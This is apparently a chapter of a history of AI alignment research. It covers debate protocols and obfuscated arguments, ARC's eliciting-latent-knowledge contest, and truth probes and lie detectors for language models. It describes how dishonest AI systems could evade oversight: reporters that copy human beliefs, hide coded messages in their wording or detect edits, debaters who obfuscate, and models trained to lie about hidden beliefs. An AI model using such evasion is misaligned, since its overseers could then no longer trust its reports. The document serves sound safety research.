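The first repair is *doubly-efficient debate*. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrated it with a language model that drafts legal contracts, where a misplaced comma can cost millions. Human experts can't read every page the model produces in training, so one debater writes the contract with a full argument for each passage, and the other looks for a wrong step in those arguments. If the second debater names one, a human judges only that step.

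The name refers to two limits on the work required. The honest debater needs only a polynomial number of computing steps, and the number of human judgements stays the same however long the argument gets. The honest debater wins even if its opponent has unlimited computing power, which the 2018 theorem had assumed both sides had.

These rules block obfuscation because each step must be small enough for a person to judge, so the honest debater can check it too. In the original example, a dishonest debater who says that the 617-digit number has no factor below $X$ would now have to write out a check of every candidate below $X$, and there could be about $10^{308}$ of them.

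The theory treats human judgement as an *oracle*, which answers questions but can't be inspected. Some of the most famous theorems about checking a single powerful prover no longer hold when the computation includes an oracle, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues made two provers compete. Competition may not always be necessary, because *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends doubly-efficient proofs with one prover to computations that use an oracle.

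Brown-Cohen and colleagues themselves stated the main drawback in 2023, which is that the debaters must be able to write out reasoning that careful people could judge in full if they had enough time. For a large piece of software, that means explaining how and why every part works and answering every plausible objection in advance. The original debate game was attractive because it avoided this by letting two debaters go straight to the one line they disagreed about.

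### A prover and an estimator

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) keeps that advantage by giving the debaters different jobs. (The first version, from June 2025, had the same three authors as the 2023 paper, and the 2026 revision added three more.) Alice, the prover, answers a question and breaks her answer into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability that each subclaim is true. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high, too low or about right. That subclaim becomes the topic of the next round, and in the last round a human judges the subclaim directly.

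Under the old rules, the opponent chose what to attack, so he had to know where the flaw was. Bob now only has to express a reasonable amount of doubt.

The payoffs reward Alice for catching Bob in an inconsistency. In each round she receives

$$w \cdot a \cdot (m - p),$$

and Bob loses the same amount. Here $p$ is the probability Bob gave the current claim, and $a$ is Alice's call: 1 for too low, −1 for too high and 0 for about right. To get $m$, the protocol draws an answer to each subclaim at random, using Bob's own probabilities, and sets $m$ to 1 if those answers support the claim and to 0 if they don't. In the last round the human's verdict takes the place of $m$. The weight $w$ grows several-fold from each round to the next.

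Suppose Bob says there is a 90% chance that a program is correct. Alice breaks this into claims about individual tests, and Bob's probabilities for those imply only a 60% chance. On average, Alice gains $0.3w$ if she said that 90% was too high and loses $0.3w$ if she said it was too low. She also gets a small opening payment with the probability Bob gave to her original answer.

Suppose Alice defends a false answer with 1,000 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob gives each subclaim a 0.1% chance of being false. Alice can't exploit these estimates, because she doesn't know which one is badly wrong. In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compared this to reviewing a program written as one giant function. Such a program is probably full of bugs, and its author may not know where they are either.

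### What the theorem guarantees

The guarantee has two parts. *Soundness* means that, however Alice lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward low without needing much more computing power than she has. *Completeness* means that an honest Alice can secure a minimum reward whatever Bob does, if she knows the answers to her own subclaims and her argument is stable, a condition explained below.

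The growing weights protect Alice when she is honest. If Bob lies about her main claim, he can keep lying until the human judges the last subclaim, or he can switch to the truth earlier. Either way, his probabilities contradict the truth or each other in some round, and Alice wins more in that round than she lost in all the earlier ones.

The soundness result has three limitations. The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates, and each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has. It therefore shows that a good strategy of limited size exists, but not that training will find it. The bound on the strategy's size also contains a factor of $q \cdot 2^{2q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is about 10 million for ten subclaims and 22 trillion for twenty. The result also holds only on average over questions, so the judge can still be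 wrong about any particular one.

### Stability

An argument is stable if small errors in the probabilities of its subclaims change the probability of the main claim only slightly. If Alice is honest but her argument is unstable, Bob can be nearly right about every subclaim and still be very wrong about her main claim, so she can win almost nothing from him.

Suppose Alice's claim rests on ten subclaims, all true, and Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. How much he doubts the main claim depends on how the subclaims support it and on whether he expects them to be false independently or together. In the table, a five-five split counts as a failed majority.

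| Support for the main claim | Doubt if subclaims fail independently | Doubt if all ten fail together | Largest possible doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten must hold | 65% | 10% | 100% |
| A majority must hold | 0.16% | 10% | 20% |

The first row is like a mathematical proof, in which every step has to be right, while the second is like a panel of witnesses who decide by majority. If ten witnesses are each wrong a tenth of the time, independently, the majority fails to get the right answer about once in 600 cases. If all ten repeat what they read in the same newspaper, and it is wrong a tenth of the time, the majority is wrong just as often, and adding ninety more witnesses who read it wouldn't help.

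Brown-Cohen and colleagues use majority voting to make arguments stable, following John von Neumann's method for building reliable machines from unreliable parts. It works if every human judgement in the argument has enough independent pieces of evidence behind it. But asking the human judge more questions of the same kind can't establish that the evidence is independent. That requires knowing how the pieces came about, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how a judge could find this out in general.

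They stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful, not to be safe. If a true answer has no stable argument, honest Alice loses and the protocol rejects the answer, which is wasteful but not dangerous. The safety of the voting method, however, does depend on the evidence being independent, because the vote can settle on a false answer if the pieces of evidence share a mistake.

The first version of the theorem also contained an error involving the same distinction. It defined stability by limiting how wrong Bob could be about each subclaim *given* the answers to the earlier ones. In the example, this allows only the kind of doubt in the table's first column of figures. But Bob can also say that the subclaims are either all true or all false. His overall probability for each one is then still only 10% off, yet his doubt about a majority vote is far above 0.16%. The corrected definition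 limits those overall probabilities instead, so it allows every arrangement of doubts, including the worst ones in the last column.

The correction greatly changes what counts as stable. The 2025 theorem required the main claim's probability to move less than half as far as those of the subclaims. Under the new definition, no ordinary argument can meet that requirement, because Bob can always suppose that all the subclaims fail at once. The new proof instead uses $\rho$, the largest factor by which the argument can multiply Bob's errors. In the example, $\rho$ is 2 for the majority vote and 10 for the chain.

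If the last round has a weight of 1, honest Alice can count on an average reward of $1/\rho^{d+1}$ in a debate of $d$ rounds. For five rounds, that is 1/64 with majority votes and 1/1,000,000 with chains. The smaller the reward, the more debates training needs before the benefit of honesty becomes visible. The main text of the revision still gives the older definition and the savings calculated from it, and only the appendix uses the new one, so it is unclear how much of the promised efficiency remains.

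### Criticism under the announcement

| Date | Limit | Who raised it |
|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Debaters must write out the full argument | The authors |
| 17 June 2025 | Honest answers need stable arguments, which may be rare | The authors |
| After 17 June 2025 | The obfuscated arguments of 2020 remain a problem | Beth Barnes |
| After 17 June 2025 | Human judges may be biased in a consistent direction | Charlie Steiner |
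| 23 June 2026 | Small language models fail to learn the game | Guan and Hou |
| 23 July 2026 | The 2025 theorem contains an error | Chen, Li and Xun |

Barnes, who had found the original flaw, wrote the most important reply to Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement. She was impressed by the technical work, but didn't think it should change anyone's mind much about whether obfuscated arguments are a problem for schemes that break questions into parts. She also thought the paper's title, which includes the phrase "avoiding obfuscation", was a bit misleading, and believed the authors would change it. The 2026 revision has the same title, though its abstract claims only to "mitigate" the problem.

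Barnes objected that the protocol excludes some honest arguments. A judge can always avoid being fooled by obfuscated arguments by rejecting everything that might be one. But some honest arguments are also long and fragile, as Barnes described in 2020, and rejecting them means losing true answers. As she read it, the stability condition rules out any argument in which errors can accumulate, such as a proof that needs every step to be correct. She concluded that the protocol doesn't solve the examples in her original post.

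This could matter a lot in some cases. For example, debaters may know that each step of a long proof is right because they have mathematical concepts that let them check it quickly. Barnes would like a protocol that distinguishes these debaters from ones who couldn't find a flaw if there were one. Prover-estimator debate treats both kinds of debaters the same unless the honest side can find a stable argument.

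She was less certain about how often the problem arises. She thought it plausible that her recipe for obfuscating arbitrary claims fails under fairly weak assumptions about how debaters' knowledge is organised. The honest players in her experiments may also have used poor tactics, and could perhaps have made steadier arguments by using independent lines of evidence.

Steiner asked what would happen if judges always rated gloomy claims as improbable. Alice could exploit this because she writes the subclaims, and Bob would have to disagree with either the judge or himself. Irving agreed that systematic bias is a big issue and gave people's optimism about new safety schemes as an example. Another commenter asked about flaws that Alice can see and Bob can't. Irving answered that Alice and Bob should be the same model or similar ones, and that the guarantee would fail if Alice were much stronger.

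### Training models to play

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full test of the protocol with trained language models. They used QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about passages often several thousand words long. Alice and Bob each started as a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, an open model with about a billion parameters. Larger commercial models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, replaced the human judge and checked each final subclaim several times.

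Training ran for up to 100 rounds, with three debates for each claim. Bob learned every round to match his probabilities to the judge's verdicts, while Alice learned by reinforcement only every fifth round. This schedule follows the theory, which assumes that Bob can adapt to any strategy Alice settles on.

Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%. Alice's average reward was mostly negative, and her behaviour hardly changed from that of the untrained model. Guan and Hou repeated the experiment with models of 3 billion and 8 billion parameters and got similar results. The 8-billion-parameter model took four days to complete 120 rounds. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob put nearly all of them at close to 50%.

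Guan and Hou's evidence doesn't establish their claim that the failure is structural and not merely a matter of scale. A model that can't break a claim into relevant parts can't play the game at all, and the limitations they list include small models, little computing power and shallow debates. Their abstract also mentions agents that exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but Alice barely changed in training and so can hardly have learned to do this. The results do show that the incentives alone aren't enough to teach small models the game, and anyone who builds on the theorem will have to solve that problem first.

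They proposed a test that uses deliberately hidden flaws, but they did not measure obfuscation. The test would be the last step of a plan that begins with making the judge's verdicts reliable.

### Whether experiments could have detected the problem

Irving, then chief scientist of the UK government's AI Security Institute, said in the discussion with Barnes that later experiments on debate and similar schemes had been "too underpowered in various ways to detect the problem". He thought this had kept researchers from studying obfuscation in detail.

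The available experiments support him. Guan and Hou's debates were too shallow for the long, branching arguments in which obfuscation arises. The earlier debates between New York University students had the same weakness as the pixel games of 2018, because debaters who can see the whole text can usually tell which statements about it are false. Brown-Cohen and colleagues cite other experiments in which language models served as both debaters and judges, with some positive signs on standard datasets. But higher accuracy on such datasets doesn't show that debate would work when both debaters know an argument has a flaw but can't find it.

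More data of the same kind wouldn't fix this. Barnes pointed out that an experiment designed to beat a baseline by a statistically significant margin needs many examples, so each has to be quick and shallow. She preferred to have well-trained judges engage deeply with a few questions, and to require them to get the answer right almost every time. Jacob Pfau, who has worked with Irving on debate, suggested asking whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, with only the debaters able to see the proof. A dishonest debater could then offer a valid proof that isn't the book's, and the honest one would have to argue about which proof is more natural.

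The critics also lack good evidence, because the experiments are weak. None of these studies measured how often trained AI debaters would use obfuscated arguments or win with them. The main evidence that they would is still the 2020 human debates about physics.

### Why the repair took longer than the discovery

Finding the flaw took 31 months from the original proposal. The first repair came 35 months after the flaw was found, and prover-estimator debate came 54 months after. The limits of prover-estimator debate appeared faster. The main one was disclosed on the day of the announcement, the first experiment followed after 12 months, and the corrected theorem after 13.

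The first repair took so long largely because few people were working on the problem. Brown-Cohen and colleagues took their model from work on doubly-efficient proofs, which theorists had described by 2015, before anyone proposed debate. Even in the 2026 revision, they wrote that earlier theory on the design of debate protocols consisted primarily of two papers, the 2018 proposal and their own first repair.

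The proof behind the second repair uses a newer idea, *outcome indistinguishability*, which means that an observer with limited computing power can't tell real outcomes from outcomes drawn at random from a forecaster's probabilities. Cynthia Dwork and four co-authors posted the idea online in November 2020, a month before Barnes and Christiano described the flaw, so theorists could have used it from the start. The repair paper also proves its own version of the result with an optimisation method from 2003, so a determined team might have got there without Dwork's paper. The repair still took until June 2025, which suggests that lack of attention was the main obstacle here too.

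Lijie Chen of Berkeley, with Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun of the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the mistake in the 2025 theorem. The corrected condition matches a quantity already used in the study of yes-or-no functions. Finding the mistake required nothing new, so a careful reader could have found it in the first week. At least eleven other people had written the paper or discussed it with its authors.

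More people have read this work since. *Debate is efficient with your time* (February 2026) cites both repairs. A newcomer who had worked through the 2025 paper alone wrote the forum post *Correlated evidence can quietly break debate's stability construction*. The post describes a gap about independence that the paper's authors had already named, and the newcomer asked for someone to check the result.

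## The contest on eliciting latent knowledge (2021–2022)

Paul Christiano, who helped propose debate and helped find its problem with obfuscated arguments, came to think that the worst difficulties would remain even if debate and similar schemes worked as intended. An AI system might still know things that people couldn't practically learn from it. In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) asked how to train such a system to report what it knows. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano had founded, published the report in December 2021. In January 2022 ARC offered cash prizes for solutions. It received 197 proposals, and by 9 March it had published objections covering about 90% of them.

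### A diamond and a camera

The report's example is a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. An AI system called the *predictor* uses the video so far and a possible series of actions by the machinery to predict what the camera will show next. People rate the predicted videos, and the system looks for actions that lead to videos people would rate highly.

Some of these actions are too complicated for anyone to follow. One plan might keep thieves out, while another might swap the diamond for a fake or put a picture of it in front of the camera, and the videos would look equally good. But to predict the video correctly when there is a picture in front of the camera, the predictor's calculations must include the fact that it is there. This is *latent knowledge*, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) means getting the predictor to report it.

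The obvious approach is to attach a second output, the *reporter*, which reads the predictor's internal calculations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" Developers would train it on scenes simple enough for people to be sure of the answers, then hope its answers stayed honest in harder ones.

Two kinds of reporter would pass this training. A *direct translator* finds whatever the predictor uses to keep track of the diamond and puts it into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person watching the video would believe and gives that as its answer.

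| What happens | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays put | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No |
| A thief takes it behind a fake picture | No | Yes |

The training data can include only the first two rows, because people would get the third wrong. Both reporters therefore get perfect scores. If people occasionally mislabel an easy scene, the human simulator scores higher, because it copies their mistakes.

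Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that Eliezer Yudkowsky had discussed essentially the same counterexample before their report, and that many researchers had raised similar problems over the previous ten years. The report added a more precise version of the problem and a way of working on it.

### Builder and breaker

ARC's method is a game between a *builder* and a *breaker*. The builder proposes a training strategy. The breaker describes a possible world in which the strategy might fail, including how the predictor works internally. The builder says what a good reporter would do in that world, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that the training could produce instead. The builder can then argue that the scenario is inconsistent or that training would produce the good reporter. If neither argument works, the builder needs a new strategy.

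The breaker can choose any possible world, even an unlikely one. In most of ARC's examples the predictor reasons with a Bayes net, a network of variables with probabilities for how each depends on others. Christiano and colleagues didn't expect a real neural network to be that tidy. They wanted strategies that work whatever a model learns, because they feared that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, leaving no time to develop another.

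A failure counts only if the model understands the question, gives a plainly wrong answer and knows that it's wrong. A model meets these conditions if its predictor foresees a thief replacing the diamond with a fake but its reporter says the diamond is still in the room.

Christiano and colleagues argued that they could test many strategies on paper in the time it would take to implement one. But a strategy can fail on paper and still work on every model anyone builds.

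### Two strategies and how they fail

The report describes nine strategies and gives a counterexample to each. One strategy is meant to improve the training data. A trusted person operates the vault, tries to fool the people watching, and then labels the result, so the data can include tampering that the observers missed.

Suppose the camera has a hundred software weaknesses that a person could think of. The operator thinks of numbers 7, 9 and 42 and exploits number 9. An observer thinks of 12, 17 and 90, finds no sign of any of them, and concludes that the diamond is safe. A reporter that simulates this observer gets the answer wrong in training, so training should favor the direct translator.

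The breaker replies with a reporter that simulates a much more thorough observer who checks for all one hundred weaknesses. This reporter matches the operator's labels whenever the predictor has detected the tampering, so the direct translator no longer has an advantage. But the predictor may later find an attack that depends on physics no human understands. The thorough observer would miss it, and the reporter would report that the diamond is safe.

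Another strategy uses the predictor's internal computation. The predictor computes the video last, and a human simulator depends on what the video will show. A direct translator can use earlier steps. If a thief steals the diamond behind a fake screen, and the screen rips an hour later, the translator can report the theft once the predictor has computed it, but the simulator also needs the predicted rip to report what people will believe. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for how much of the predictor's computation it relies on, and for how much computation it does itself.

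The breaker responds with a thief who tampers with the camera first and will take the diamond only if nobody can ever find out. Once the tampering succeeds, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A bad reporter can stop as soon as it establishes either that the diamond is safe or that people will think so. It finishes sooner than an honest reporter, so the penalty favours it.

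Each strategy appeared in public with its counterexample, so the public lag is zero. The report doesn't date the private work behind them. Some counterexamples were tentative. Christiano and colleagues called their case against checking a reporter's answers for consistency "very far from watertight". Christiano gave about a 50% chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case, and a 25% chance of major progress within a year.

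### The contest

*Prizes for ELK proposals* (2022), from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), offered $5,000 for any strategy that survived all the counterexamples ARC had described so far, even if a new one could defeat it. To win $50,000, a strategy had to be one ARC hadn't considered, and either seem sufficiently promising or take a new idea to break. ARC also offered intermediate amounts, including for entries that came with new counterexamples.

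To help entrants, ARC listed nine features that make a world hard for ELK. For example, the predictor's model of the world may be far larger than any human's, and undetectable tampering may have nothing recognisable in common with the detectable kind. A strategy had to work in a world with all nine features, or come with an argument that some were impossible. ARC also awarded a total of $11,000 for four earlier proposals and added their counterexamples to its list.

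Holden Karnofsky, a board member of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), publicised the contest in its opening week with *Consider trying the ELK contest (I am)*. In the first round, ARC evaluated 30 proposals from 25 people. It awarded $70,000 to eight people, according to its *ELK First Round Contest Winners* (2022), though the list has only seven different names, one of which appears twice. The largest award was $20,000, to Sam Marks. Karnofsky would have won $15,000 but was ineligible.

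According to Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* (2022), ARC awarded prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 to 32 of the 197 proposals and honourable mentions of $1,000 each to another 24, for a total of $274,000. More than a quarter of the proposals therefore won money, but none won $50,000.

### What people proposed

ARC grouped the entries by the counterexample that defeats them. It gave honourable mentions to the first two ideas in the table, and prizes to the others if they avoided the simpler counterexamples.

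| Idea | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that vary with the predictor's internal state | The reporter uses that state like dice, to pick a story that fits the video |
| Penalise reporters that would help predict what people believe | The reporter scrambles its model of people so that nothing else can use it |
| Reward answers that help a second AI system | The reporter hides a code in its answers |
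| Penalise abrupt changes in the answers | The predictor's own internal states may change abruptly |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | It can take less reading to learn what people will believe than to learn the truth |
| Compress the predictor's state first | The best compression may keep only what a person would believe |
| Edit the predictor's state and check that the answers still make sense | The reporter spots the edit and makes up suitable answers |
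| Train reporters for a series of gradually stronger predictors | A predictor may develop a completely new way of modelling the world |
| Let the predictor pass work to a model of human reasoning | It describes a fictional scene that gets the model to do useful calculations |

The most popular idea was to make the reporter useful to a second AI system. Honest answers are a convenient summary of what is happening, so they should help a system with limited computing power do tasks such as guessing the predictor's internal state. But a dishonest reporter could pass on the same information through its choice of wording, using "yes" for 1 and "yes, it is" for 0. ARC thought a reporter could nearly always use this trick, and gave entries vulnerable to it only an honourable mention.

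Better entries limited the reporter to a few fixed answers and required those answers to be consistent. To break these, ARC imagined a reporter that hides its code in its answers about facts the video doesn't settle, such as what is happening on the dark side of the moon. Developers could avoid questions about the moon, but whenever tampering is possible, the video also leaves many relevant facts unsettled, including whether any tampering took place. ARC wasn't sure a reporter could hide its code this way efficiently, so it counted the possibility as a substantial extra assumption and paid prizes to the entries that forced it to make that assumption.

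ARC credited Marks with the idea of penalising abrupt changes. Suppose a thief puts up a fake screen in one second, then in half a second, then in a quarter, and so on until the tenth attempt, when it goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth attempts are almost the same, but a human simulator's answer switches from "there was a theft" to "the diamond is safe". Penalising such jumps should favour the direct translator.

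The difficulty is defining a small change. If the predictor stores its beliefs as sentences, inserting the word "not" barely alters its internal state but greatly changes what it believes. A direct translator's answers would then also change sharply. ARC said it had found no definition of continuity that avoids such problems, which doesn't mean that none exists.

The idea of training a series of reporters resembles a common view among machine-learning researchers that a system which is honest early in training will stay honest because each later update is small. ARC replied that a predictor might start to use a second way of modelling the world alongside its first. An honest reporter would then need a new set of translations, and adding a human simulator for the new part could be simpler. The resulting reporter might be honest about some of what the predictor knows and dishonest about the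 rest.

### How much of it was new

ARC said that several entries contained "perspectives, tricks, or counterexamples" that were new to it. But it also said that most entries explored approaches that, at a high level, it had also considered, and that it had underestimated how much the proposals would converge.

The results give some support to the second statement. ARC credited individuals or teams 29 times across six families of ideas, and 16 of those credits were for making the reporter useful to a second AI system. Another six were for limiting what the reporter reads, which closely resembles a strategy in ARC's own report. The unclaimed $50,000 suggests that ARC saw no proposal that was both new and promising enough, although it awarded the prizes at its discretion.

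The first statement is harder to check, because ARC didn't say which tricks or counterexamples were new to it. ARC was also judging its own originality, and considering an approach "at a high level" can mean anything from a passing thought to weeks of work.

The entrants were not independent, either. ARC had pointed them all to the same long report and said in the contest rules that it was most interested in strategies that look inside the model. One person who won a prize for an earlier proposal estimated that they would have been about half as likely to think of it without reading a comment by Scott Viteri, and suggested giving Viteri a quarter of the prize. Because the entrants had read so much of the same material, their convergence is only weak evidence that few good ideas remained.

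### How fast the entries fell, and to whom

ARC first planned to evaluate entries until the end of January, according to a comment on *Prizes for ELK proposals*, but later moved the deadline to 15 February. The first round covered entries submitted before 14 January, and the dated links under *Prizes for ELK proposals* show that ARC had announced the winners by 26 January. ARC published the full results, with the counterexamples, 22 days after the final deadline. The counterexamples therefore appeared at most about nine weeks after the entries were submitted, compared with 31 months between the debate proposal and the obfuscated arguments problem.

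These intervals are not directly comparable, because ARC only had to describe a possible world in which a strategy fails, while Barnes and Christiano had to show that a dishonest debater could win arguments in ordinary language. ARC also had counterexamples ready, and reviewers who have already worked out why one strategy fails can quickly reject similar ones. For example, ARC reused the counterexample about the cautious thief almost unchanged against entries that let the reporter choose which parts of the predictor to read.

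ARC wrote nearly all of the published refutations. Some entrants found their own critics. *Some hacky ELK ideas*, for example, thanks Adam Shimi, Alex Flint and Rob Miles for discussion and counterexamples. Entrants could also email ARC an outline, and ARC would reply, if it had time, with a verdict such as "This qualifies" or "This is unlikely to be on track for something that qualifies".

The feedback was uneven. One person posted two rejected sketches under the contest announcement and asked what was wrong with them. The first person to reply identified the counterexample that ruled out one sketch but wasn't sure about the other. Another entrant reported getting short comments on the introductory part of their entry, none on the analysis, and no answer to a follow-up. ARC admitted that its standards had differed slightly between the two halves of the contest and that it had no doubt made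 plenty of mistakes, which it didn't have time to correct.

### Proposals or reviewers

The contest added many proposers but hardly any reviewers, so it mainly tested whether more people would produce better proposals. According to ARC, they mostly produced variations on ideas it already had. One would expect this if a solution depends on concepts nobody has developed yet. But the contest lasted only about six weeks, which is too short to produce an idea that takes a year to develop, and a major purpose was to help people understand the problem well enough to start contributing.

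Not all the entrants were new to the subject. The people credited in the results include Victoria Krakovna, who had worked on impact measures, Beth Barnes, and Carl Shulman, whom Christiano and colleagues had thanked for comments on the report.

The contest barely tested whether more reviewers would find flaws sooner. Such a test would need a prize for breaking a proposal that its authors believe in. ARC had no such proposal, since it stated in its report that all nine strategies fail in the worst case. A commenter on the report had suggested a tournament for both builders and breakers, and the reply was that ARC was planning a narrower contest focused on proposals. The shutdown contest of 2023 also asked mainly for new ideas.

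In the contest, finding people willing to propose strategies was easier than giving each a proper answer. If ARC had received 2,000 entries, it would probably have needed either more reviewers or much shorter replies. Extra reviewers could have worked through the entries in parallel, using the counterexamples ARC had already published. Finding a strategy that survives those counterexamples is a different kind of work, and ARC later approached it through anomaly detection, which looks for cases where a model's answer has an unusual cause.

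## Consistency probes and anomaly detection (2022–2025)

ARC set out its anomaly-detection plan in November 2022. A few weeks later, three researchers at Berkeley and one at Peking University published another way to find out what a model knows, with code that anyone could run. Critics demonstrated the main flaw in their method in less than seven months. In almost four years, no one has shown that ARC's plan works or that it can't.

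### A probe that needs no labels

A language model predicts the next word by first turning the text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A *probe* is a small program that reads the activations and outputs one number, such as the probability that a statement is true. Developers usually train probes on statements that people have labelled true or false, but nobody can label statements that are beyond human knowledge.

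*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), a method meant to find a probe that tracks truth without using labels. CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". Exactly one is true, so a probe that tracks truth should give the pair probabilities that add up to one. Burns and colleagues thought few other features inside a model would behave this way.

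If the probe gives the two statements probabilities $p^+$ and $p^-$, training minimises the average, over all questions, of

$$\big[p^+ - (1 - p^-)\big]^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2.$$

The first term penalises probabilities that don't add up to one. The second keeps the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of $0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05$, while 0.5 and 0.5 give 0.25, and 1 and 0 give zero.

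A probe could also get a low loss just by detecting whether a statement ends in "Yes" or "No". To prevent this, Burns and colleagues normalised the activations, mainly by subtracting the average activations for all the "Yes" statements from those for each "Yes" statement, and likewise for "No".

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across five models and ten datasets, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly (after correcting for any bias towards one answer) and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. The CCS loss doesn't determine which end of the probe's scale means "true", so Burns and colleagues scored each probe both ways on the test data and kept the better result, which means a CCS probe can't score below 50%.

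They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with wrongly answered questions. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%. CCS accuracy on the same model stayed above 80%, which suggested that the probe could find correct answers in the model's internal activations even when its outputs were wrong.

### From warning to demonstration

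The first warnings came the same month. In *My reservations about discovering latent knowledge*, Huben (2022) pointed out that language models are good at role-play, so a model might contain hundreds of consistent viewpoints besides its own, and CCS could pick up any of them. Burns had expected only a few such features, for example one for what people believe and one for what the model believes.

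Huben also doubted the normalisation. Suppose a feature is 1 for "Yes" statements and −1 for "No" statements, but has the wrong sign 10% of the time. Its average over the "Yes" statements is 0.8, so after subtraction most "Yes" statements have a value of 0.2 and the exceptions have −1.8. Most "No" statements have −0.2 and the exceptions have 1.8. The sign still separates "Yes" from "No" 90% of the time, and a probe that uses the sign will have a low loss.

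Huben emailed Burns about this. Burns replied that in practice the method seemed to work and not to find odd features of this kind, which satisfied Huben. Similarly, a reader had raised and then withdrawn the lottery-ticket objection to Armstrong's formula.

In June 2023 two philosophers, Levinstein and Herrmann, showed in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* that the worry was justified. They rebuilt CCS on Meta's LLaMA 30b, using short factual sentences and their negations. The probes reached a low loss but were right only 50% to 57% of the time. They had mostly learned to detect the word "not". Probes on the model's last layer gave sentences without a negation an average probability of being true of 0.968, and negated ones 0.035, though only about half of each were true.

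Levinstein and Herrmann agreed that a better normalisation might fix this, but they had a more general objection. If "the sentence is true" and its opposite have probabilities that add up to one, so do "the sentence is true and most people believe it" and its opposite. Requiring the probabilities to obey the other laws of probability too would rule out some alternatives, but many would remain.

In December 2023, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues proved a formal version of this objection in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains the letter z, a probe can output $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for questions that have the property, and the reverse for the rest. Both terms of the loss are then zero for every question. With 1,000 questions, $2^{1000}$ sets of answers get a perfect score, and the loss does not favor the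 one that matches the truth.

The theorem doesn't show that CCS will find a useless property. A simple probe can't express most of these labellings, and the one it learns depends on what is prominent in the activations. So Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google Research also ran experiments.

In one experiment, they added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each film review and trained probes to tell positive reviews from negative ones. On a 70-billion-parameter model, the accuracy of CCS and two other label-free methods fell to 50%. Many of the CCS probes sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word instead. A probe trained with labels still worked well, so the activations did contain information about whether a review was positive.

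A more realistic test than adding "Banana" to the end of half the entries used a character called Alice, who classifies texts by topic but always gives the wrong answer when the text is about a company, because she dislikes capitalism. The prompt showed a few of her answers and stopped before the next one. The CCS probes differed only in their random starting values. They did well on topics other than companies, but on texts about companies, almost half predicted Alice's answer instead of the right one.

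Alice resembles the human simulator from ARC's 2021 report, which answers with what a person would believe. Farquhar and colleagues expected any method that relies on consistency to have the same problem, since a simulated person's beliefs can be consistent too. Their evidence for this was more mixed than their evidence against CCS. The other label-free methods mostly got the company texts right. Another test stated Alice's opinion outright in the prompt, and Farquhar and colleagues acknowledged that the probes there might only have detected whether two words matched.

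Others had noticed parts of the problem during 2023. According to Farquhar and colleagues, Fabien Roger built several different probes that all had low loss and high accuracy, and Scott Emmons pointed out that a standard statistical method was 97–98% as effective as CCS without using consistency. Most of CCS's accuracy seemed to come from the paired statements.

### What became of truth probes

*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (July 2024) tried to fix the problem with a new normalisation meant to remove distracting features. Other researchers went back to using labelled data. *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* (2025) cites a 2023 result by Marks and Tegmark that a very simple labelled probe, based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements, works well.

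Labelled probes also have problems. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested four lie detectors on 31 models that had been prompted to lie, and all four did better on more capable models. Cooney then trained 13 models to hold a hidden belief and say the opposite. Every detector that used activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models. Only a judge that read the models' written reasoning still did well, partly because Cooney had used that reasoning to verify the hidden beliefs.

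Role-play also still causes problems for probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight published probes on 8,916 answers from three models playing characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, especially at separating right from wrong answers given by the same character. Huben warned about this kind of confusion in December 2022.

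A probe may not be the best tool. Anthropic reported in 2025 that asking a model whether its own statements were truthful gave an average score of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Its best technique, which used a model trained for honesty as the judge, reached 0.88. Berger (2026) found in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* that some models can reliably mislead people without saying anything false, which a detector of falsehoods isn't built to catch.

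### Detecting an unusual reason

ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returned to the diamond in the vault. Developers would collect many cases in which the diamond appears on camera and nobody has tampered with anything, and find an explanation of why the model predicts those images. For each new plan, they would check whether the same explanation still applies, so they wouldn't have to know in advance what tampering looks like. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the predicted video looks the same, but the explanation no longer applies.

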